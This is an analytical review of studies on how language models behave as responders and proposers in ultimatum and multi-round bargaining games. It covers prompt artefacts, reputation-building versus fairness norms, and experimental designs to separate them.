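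Occasional random answers can raise the average stated minimum. If a model would accept any offer but one time in ten gives a random minimum between 0 and 100 per cent, its average minimum is 5 per cent. The errors cannot cancel out because no minimum can be below zero. The median would still be zero, so researchers should report the median and the spread as well as the mean.

The order in which the model gives its decision and its explanation also matters. Language models produce text in order, so an explanation can influence a decision only if it comes first. Araujo and Uhlig asked for the explanation first, while Ferraz and colleagues asked for the decision first.

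### Units, answer order and randomness

Araujo and Uhlig asked for thresholds between 0 and 1 but described the sums in dollars. If a model dividing $10 answers 0.5, it could mean half the sum or 50 cents, so its threshold could be 50 or 5 per cent. Asking for both a fraction and a dollar amount would expose contradictions. Yadav and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their own prompt, which did not specify whom an "unfavourable" offer was unfavourable to. Selfless responders used the word for accepted offers that averaged $4.37 out of $10.

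Models may also favour whichever answer comes first. In the prompts of Ferraz and colleagues, acceptance always comes before rejection, and the equal split is always option A. A model that leans towards the first option would look more accepting as a responder and fairer as a proposer. Reversing the order in half of the prompts would cancel out this bias.

Token limits probably removed some of Araujo and Uhlig's answers selectively, which does the most harm if models produce their longest reasoning about low offers. Aher and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using next-word probabilities. They adjusted the prompt wording until the combined probability of the permitted answers was close to 100 per cent, and only then looked at the acceptance rates. The combined probability reached 99.5 per cent for text-davinci-002.

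Temperature can also change a rejection rate without changing which answer the model considers more likely. If a one-word answer has probability P at a temperature of 1, its odds at temperature T are

(P/(1 − P))^(1/T).

A model that accepts 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 would accept 62 per cent at 0.8 and 88 per cent at 0.2, while a model that always accepts would not change. When Ferraz and colleagues compared 0.2 with 0.8, the responders' acceptance rates changed by 5 percentage points on average, probably because many models were already close to always accepting or always rejecting. The largest change was 27 points, so temperature can still have a large effect on a particular model.

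Asking the same question many times doesn't solve these problems, because a thousand answers to one prompt give a precise rejection rate only for that wording. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) notes that with 30 runs per model and almost no variation within each, any difference between the models' averages looks highly reliable. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 20 to 60 per cent of the sum across models, so a result from one model is also weak evidence about the others.

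### A test that separates wording from offers

A better experiment would vary the offer and the wording together. Suppose a model responds in a single game over 100 units, with offers of 5, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 80. The experimenter writes the rules in six ways, translates each version into three languages, and asks for either a yes-or-no answer or the minimum offer the model would accept, which makes 6 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 216 combinations. Tak and colleagues did part of this by using several prompt templates for each offer.

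With 20 answers to each prompt, the yes-or-no half needs 2,160 answers. The half that asks for a minimum acceptable offer needs only 360, because each stated minimum implies a decision on all six offers. The experimenter should reverse the order of "accept" and "reject" in half of the yes-or-no prompts, and leave out names and personas.

The experimenter should also choose the offers rather than let another copy of the model make them. In the original design of the *Benchmarking* study, each model played against itself, and seven of the nine never received the offers that would have tested them as responders. Offers of 50 and 80 are needed to identify models that reject essentially every offer, as Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 did in that study.

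For each feature of the prompt, the experimenter then averages the acceptance rates at each setting and calculates the variance of those averages. The table shows invented results for two models that both accept 60 per cent of offers overall.

| Feature | Model A: acceptance (%) | Variance | Model B: acceptance (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, from 5 to 80 | 10, 20, 50, 80, 100, 100 | 1,300 | 50, 54, 58, 62, 66, 70 | 47 |
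| Language | 63, 60, 57 | 6 | 85, 55, 40 | 350 |
| Yes or no, stated minimum | 64, 56 | 16 | 75, 45 | 225 |
| Paraphrase | 56, 58, 60, 60, 62, 64 | 7 | 45, 50, 60, 60, 70, 75 | 108 |

The size of the offer accounts for nearly all the variance in Model A's averages. For Model B, the prompt's language, its wording and the answer format together account for more than fourteen times as much variance as the offer. Model B's acceptance rate still rises with the offer, but its rejections are largely an artefact of how the question is asked. An experimenter who tested Model B only in the first language, with yes-or-no answers, could easily miss how much the prompt and answer format matter.

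Averaging over all offers can hide an artefact that affects only the low ones. For example, if a model always accepts offers of 50 and 80, a 30-point gap in rejection rates between languages at the other four offers shrinks to 20 points in the overall average. The experimenter should therefore repeat the calculation for the low offers alone. If the model mostly rejects an offer of 20 under some wordings and mostly accepts it under others that are just as clear, its rejection of that offer is an artefact. The experimenter should tolerate a larger gap between the two elicitation methods, because people's own rejection rates differ by about 13 points between them.

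The experiment also needs a change that should affect the responder's decisions, such as paying it 20 units whenever it rejects. A responder that cares only about money should then reject offers below 20 and accept those above. In the *Benchmarking* study, only one model set its threshold at the value of such an outside option. If a payment of 20 units changes a model's rejection rate less than a paraphrase does, the model is barely responding to the payoffs, and its rejections don't show either fairness or self-interest.

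## Repeated bargaining: do language models reject to win better offers later?

A language model that rejects low offers under every clear wording could be following a fairness norm or giving up a little now to get better offers later. Repeated games can separate these two explanations. Suppose two players divide 10 units in each of five rounds, and the proposer starts by offering 2. A responder who accepts 2 every time earns 10, while one who rejects the first offer and then gets 5 in each of the other four rounds earns 20. Rejecting an offer of 2 in the last round only loses 2, because there are no later offers to improve.

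A responder building a reputation should therefore stop rejecting unfair offers in the last round. It should also reject more often when later proposers can see its record, as people did in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment. A responder that follows a norm about unfair offers should keep rejecting them in the last round, and should not reject more often when its record is visible.

The reputation account also predicts early rejections. If one rejection raises all later offers from 2 to 5, rejecting is worthwhile even in round four, because the responder then earns 5 instead of 4 over the last two rounds. If it raises them only to 3, rejecting is worthwhile in the first two rounds, breaks even in the third and loses money after that.

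Two fully rational players who both knew which round was last would never reject an offer. A rejection in the last round cannot win better offers later, so a rejection in the round before cannot change how the last round is played, and so on back to the first. The test therefore needs proposers who raise their offers after a rejection. The responder should also face the same low offer in early and late rounds, because otherwise a change in the offers could explain a fall in rejections.

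### Rejections near the end of the game

In Guo's five-round games between copies of GPT-4, proposers made lower offers to selfish responders in the last two rounds, but their offers to fair responders, who rejected more often, showed no downward trend over the last three. Guo suggests that selfish responders encouraged low offers by readily accepting them, which is what the reputation account requires. The two kinds of responder also had different instructions, so a program that rejected at random would be a cleaner test of how proposers react to rejection.

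*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes a ten-round version with 300 pairs of language-model agents, whose profiles came from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The mean offer fell from 40.0 in the first round to 26.9 in the last. The rejection rate rose to 19 per cent in round seven, then fell to about 2 per cent by the end.

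The paper interprets the rejections as agents punishing unfair proposals at their own expense. The late drop in rejections is hard to reconcile with that reading, because offers were by then much lower than at the start, and a responder with a fixed threshold should have rejected more of them. If the agents knew that round ten was the last, the drop fits the idea that they had been rejecting to win better offers later. If they did not know, they may have given up on rejecting because it had failed to stop offers from falling.

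*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares the last two rounds of ten-round cooperation games across 25 models. Some models cooperated more than half the time in round nine but less than 10 per cent of the time in round ten, which the paper links to the theory of reputation-building. Others still cooperated most of the time in round ten, when the other player could no longer punish them for defecting. An experimenter could sort ultimatum-game responders in the same way by offering each one 2 out of 10 in both of the last two rounds.

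### Strategies written in advance

Sreedhar and Chilton (2025), in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could reproduce human play over five rounds, with $1 to divide in each. In one design, a single model wrote a strategy for both players and then simulated the whole game. In the other, two copies of the model played each other, each with a private description of itself as greedy or fair. Sreedhar and Chilton ran ten simulations for each of the four pairings of greedy and fair players. They did not explain the rules, because the models could work them out from the game's name.

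With GPT-4, separate copies produced human-like games 87.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the single model. The gap was widest when both players were greedy, with 80 per cent for the separate copies and 10 per cent for the single model.

These figures measure agreement with rules that Sreedhar and Chilton derived from earlier research on people. A fair responder had to reject anything below $0.40 and accept the rest. A greedy one had to reject even an equal split, which people almost never do. After a rejection, the proposer had to raise its offer slightly. A responder who had accepted nothing was expected to lower its threshold, and perhaps abandon it by round five. The scoring therefore counts the reputation pattern as part of human-like play. Sreedhar and Chilton do not report how much later offers changed after a rejection, so a high score can't show that rejecting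 led to better offers.

A responder could earn slightly more by rejecting early offers from one greedy proposer, which planned to start at $0.10 and add perhaps $0.05 after each rejection. If the proposer kept offering $0.10 until rejected, a responder who always accepted would earn $0.50 over five rounds. Rejecting the first one or two offers would raise that to $0.60, but rejecting the first three would bring it back to $0.50.

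Another strategy, for a greedy responder, started with a threshold of $0.40 and allowed the responder to lower it if offers stayed low. In the last round, the responder was to accept any positive offer because some gain is better than none, though the same sentence of the strategy then contradicts this by setting the final threshold at $0.15. As written, the strategy fits the pattern that the last-round test is meant to detect.

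An earlier version of the study, *Simulating Human Strategic Behavior* (2024), contains a game in which the proposer planned to offer $0.50, drop to $0.40 after several acceptances, and add $0.10 after any rejection. The responder accepted every recorded offer, so the proposer never used the planned increase. When the offer fell to $0.40 in round four, rejecting it would have cost the responder $0.40 to gain $0.10 in the last round.

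GPT-4 can evidently describe the strategy of rejecting an offer to win better ones later, but it may have learned this from its training text. Sreedhar and Chilton think this unlikely, since a single model that repeated known examples should have done well too. However, the single model often failed by leaving out part of a plan, such as what the proposer should do after an acceptance, and a model can easily do that with a strategy it has copied.

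### When a rejection leads to a counter-offer

In many bargaining games, a responder who rejects an offer can make a counteroffer. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that includes such games. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each round of delay reduces what the money is worth to them. In a sample game with $1,000, the first player offers the second $100. The second rejects this, proposes an equal split and gets it. The second player's money loses 10 per cent of its value each round, so its $500 is worth $450.

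That responder doesn't need a fairness norm to reject low offers. If it expects a share s in the next round, it should reject any offer below γs, where γ is its discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and an equal split expected next round, it should reject anything below 45 per cent. A responder interested only in money should therefore accept an offer of 40 per cent in the ordinary ultimatum game but reject it in this one, so rejection rates from the two games are not comparable.

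Shapira and colleagues collected about 33,700 bargaining games between 13 models. In half of the versions, the players knew the game would end after 12 rounds, and in the rest the limit was distant and unknown. They measured efficiency as the total value the players receive after discounting, which falls when a deal is late or never made. A known 12-round limit lowered efficiency by 3 to 4 percentage points. A failed deal gets the maximum fairness score because both players receive nothing, so a high score doesn't show that the players agreed on a fair division.

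Failed deals must have been rare in the games with no known limit. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) reports that the models made about 92,800 decisions, fewer than three per game, and that a game of this kind runs to round 99 if no deal is reached. If half of the games were of this kind, at most about 4 per cent of that half can have ended without a deal.

People also played against one of the models, Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the model made the first offer, the correlation between that offer and its final payoff was 0.63, compared with only 0.18 when a person made the first offer. Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first number they hear. A model that rejected low first offers and countered with something near half would also weaken the link, even without any special resistance to anchoring.

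### Rejections on the last turn

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* provides evidence that GPT-4 does not reject offers only to win better ones later. GPT-4 received each possible offer from 0 to 10 units 20 times. In the ordinary two-turn game, it accepted nearly every positive offer. In the three-turn version, where the player who made the first proposal also makes the final decision, it rejected smaller offers more often, even though rejecting on the last turn could not bring a better offer.

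Either a fairness norm or confusion could explain this. The player with the final decision also starts the game with all the money, so GPT-4 may have treated a low offer as a bad price for something it already owned. It may even have overlooked that rejecting would forfeit everything. The paper notes that all the models it tested had trouble with the rules.

A confused player can also look like a tough bargainer. In one longer game, GPT-4 offered GPT-3.5 an equal split, and GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible trade. GPT-4 corrected the error twice and ended up offering most of its money, which GPT-3.5 accepted. GPT-3.5 did better than if it had accepted the first offer, but there is no sign that it held out deliberately.

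Deliberately playing tough was riskier. The researchers told some copies of GPT-4, playing second, to be cunning and to insult and humiliate the opponent. Among games with a winner, these copies got more than half of the money 82 per cent of the time, while ordinary copies almost never did. But their average payoff, about 49 out of 100, was much the same as without the instruction, because some games ended with no agreement. For example, an average of 70 per successful deal would fall to 49 overall if three games in ten failed.

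### Bargaining in an open competition

In August 2026, a public competition based on GLEE let agents from many teams play one another. The pool mixed people, language-model agents and programs with fixed rules, so its acceptance rates are not those of language models alone.

Srivastava and Aqlan entered an agent that follows fixed rules and does not use a language model. In one set of games, where players did not know each other's discount factors or when the game would end, opponents accepted 83 per cent of its opening offers of exactly half, but only 61 per cent of its opening offers of 48 per cent. This looks like a norm of equal division, but there are other possible explanations. A fixed program could reject any offer below half, and a payoff-seeking opponent could reject 48 per cent if a counter-offer of half was likely to succeed.

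The opponents' patience also affected what they would accept. In one common setting, Srivastava and Aqlan estimate a median threshold of about 51 per cent for agents that lost nothing by waiting, and 28 per cent for agents whose money lost a fifth of its value each round. A concern for payoffs would produce this difference, but a simple fairness norm would not. The difference is still much smaller than in the theoretical equilibrium of a game that could go on for ever, where the thresholds would be 100 and 17 per cent.

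Most opponents also seemed consistent. Of the 19,454 that accepted some offers and rejected others, 93 per cent behaved as if they had one threshold for the whole game. This is weak evidence that few of them lowered their thresholds as the end approached, because the agent was designed to raise each new offer above any that the opponent had already rejected. Opponents therefore seldom had a chance to accept less than they had turned down.

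Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, found that the same named opponents became less likely to accept nearly equal offers during the competition, with their acceptance rate falling from 45 to 33 per cent in 18 hours. The opponents may have learned that rejecting offers brought better ones, or their developers may have changed their instructions.

Galat and Rizoiu also tried using the specific offer to estimate the value of rejecting it. Their agent did no better, and they abandoned the method. They explain that the data came from a period when opponents were becoming tougher, so the method undervalued rejection and the agent accepted too often. An agent that learns from experience when to reject can therefore be wrong if the other players change.

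### Training models to bargain

Researchers have trained language agents to negotiate since at least 2017, when *Deal or no deal?* (Lewis et al.) described agents that learn to conduct whole negotiation dialogues. Recent work applies reinforcement learning to large language models, with a reward that a program can calculate from the final price.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trains a seller that can negotiate with up to three buyers. The reward for a sale is the fraction of the gap between cost and list price that the seller captured. No deal earns 0, and breaking the instructions, for example by selling below cost, earns −1. If the cost is 50 and the list price is 100, a sale at 60 earns 0.2 and one at 80 earns 0.6. A seller with an offer of 60 should reject it if the chance of selling at 80 later is above one in three. Training like this should make a model reject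 low offers only when doing so raises its expected reward, since the reward includes nothing for punishing a stingy buyer.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as a buyer, with a reward that balances a good price against the risk of no deal. According to the paper, the training affected the reward more than model size did. Reasoning models without this training, including GPT-5.4, reached deals at least 91.2 per cent of the time, and the trained buyer's rate was comparable. The trained buyer therefore seems to have gained mainly through better prices.

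Both papers measure the captured share only on completed deals, which overstates how well stubborn players do. A seller that captures 80 per cent of the available gain in completed deals but closes only 60 per cent of its negotiations averages 48 per cent overall. A seller that captures 60 per cent and closes 95 per cent averages 57 per cent.

A model can bargain hard without losing many deals if it concedes in time. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) compares untrained models on trades that could benefit both sides. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded enough to achieve both a high share of the gains and a high deal rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly, and as a seller it captured 72.6 per cent of the gains but had the lowest deal rate.

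The table compares the share of games that ended without a deal across these studies. It also includes two more games from Sinha and colleagues' experiment on language.

| Source | Game and player | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Selling an object, four languages | 0–3% |
| Sinha and colleagues | Exchanging resources, four languages | 8–10% |
| *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade* | Gemini 2.5 Pro as buyer | 3.3% |
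| *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade* | Gemini 2.5 Pro as seller | 8.3% |
| *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate* | Reasoning models as buyers | At most 8.8% |
| Galat and Rizoiu | Dividing a sum, main competition agent | About 1% |
| Srivastava and Aqlan | Replayed games, final agent | At most 0.15% |
| Srivastava and Aqlan | Replayed games, equal splits only | About 20% |
| Srivastava and Aqlan | Replayed games, equilibrium demands only | 30–34% |

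The "equal splits only" agent always proposes half and rejects anything less, except in a known last round, when it takes any positive offer. It failed to reach a deal in one game in five, which suggests that such a rigid norm prevents many deals even when both sides can keep making offers. In these replays, however, simulated opponents made only small further concessions once their recorded moves ran out, so live opponents might have settled more often.

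A failed deal also doesn't always destroy money. In the resource exchange, each player keeps what it started with. In the selling game, the two sides' average gains add up to exactly 20 in every language, which is the whole amount available in the original version of the game. The averages must therefore leave out failed games, so they don't show the gains lost when hard bargaining prevented a deal.

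### Rejecting a loss

A voting experiment in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) shows why a high rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is giving up some of its own payoff to punish unfairness. Copies of a Qwen model represented three groups. One representative requested a plan, and another chose the single offer that all three then voted on. If any of them voted no, every group received its fallback payoff.

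In one game, the fallback payoffs were 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan that would pay 51, 58 and 60, but the first, who controlled the offer, proposed one that would pay 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, and its group got the fallback payoff of 42 points rather than 33.

Of 120 offers, the representatives voted down all 83 that would have left their group worse off and approved all 37 that benefited everyone. They rejected offers to get a higher payoff. The representative who rejected 33 gained 9, whereas a responder who rejects 2 in the ultimatum game loses 2. Ali told the voters to maximise their group's payoff, showed them how the offer compared with the fallback, and used the model only after it had rejected all six losing offers in a screening test. Each game had just one final offer, so a rejection could not bring a better one.

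The approved offers are a better test of whether voters will give up points to reject an offer. Sixteen of the 37 were compromises that favoured the proposer over the representative who had made the request. In the game above, such a compromise would have given the groups 57, 47 and 50 points, with the second group getting only 5 of the 29 points gained. People often reject such a small share. None of the voters rejected one of these compromises, although their instructions gave them no reason to care about the other groups.

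Most failures came from the proposer's choice of offer, which was often a plan that one voter had an obvious reason to reject. When Ali showed proposers how many groups each plan would benefit, agreements that helped everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60.

Without help, models do not always correctly compare an offer with what they would get by rejecting it. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, one version of the ultimatum game paid the responder 40 points for rejecting. Qwen3-32B still accepted offers of 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points. It rejected offers of 10 to 30, close to the range that people reject in the ordinary game, so it may have been using a remembered cutoff instead of comparing the payoffs.

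### The missing visibility experiment

No published study appears to have varied whether later proposers can see a language model's past rejections. Comparing five-round games, where the same proposer sees every rejection, with single games, where no later proposer does, can't isolate the effect because the games differ in other ways. The GLEE competition came close to such a test unintentionally, because Srivastava and Aqlan's agent keeps notes on opponents it has met by name at least 25 times. A named agent that rejected low offers could in principle get better ones in later games, but nobody compared named agents with otherwise identical anonymous ones.

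A proper experiment could have a model respond in ten games over 10 units, each with a new proposer. Every prompt would need to include a summary of the model's earlier decisions, since it otherwise starts each conversation with no memory of them. One group of responders would be told that nobody else sees this record, a second that proposers see it before choosing an offer, and a third that proposers see it only after their offers are final. In the third group, the record would be public but couldn't help the responder get better offers.

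All three groups should receive an offer of 2 in the first and last games. The table shows how often different kinds of responder should reject it.

| Responder | Record hidden | Seen before offers | Seen after offers | Last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a reputation | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Follows a norm | Often | Often | Often | Often |
| Reacts to any mention of a record | Rarely | Often | Often | Often, if the prompt mentions one |

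The first three columns refer to the first game, before the responder has seen how proposers react. The third kind of responder's behaviour could be an artefact of the prompt, or the responder could have learned from human writing that people act differently when others are watching. Rewording the description of the record would help to distinguish these explanations. If the true rejection rates were 30 per cent with a hidden record and 50 per cent with a visible one, about 95 answers per group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

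The experimenter should also test the proposers. Half of them would see that a responder had rejected an offer of 2 in each of three earlier games, and the other half that it had accepted 2 each time. If both groups made the same offers, a model that rejected low offers to build a reputation would give up money without getting better offers in return.
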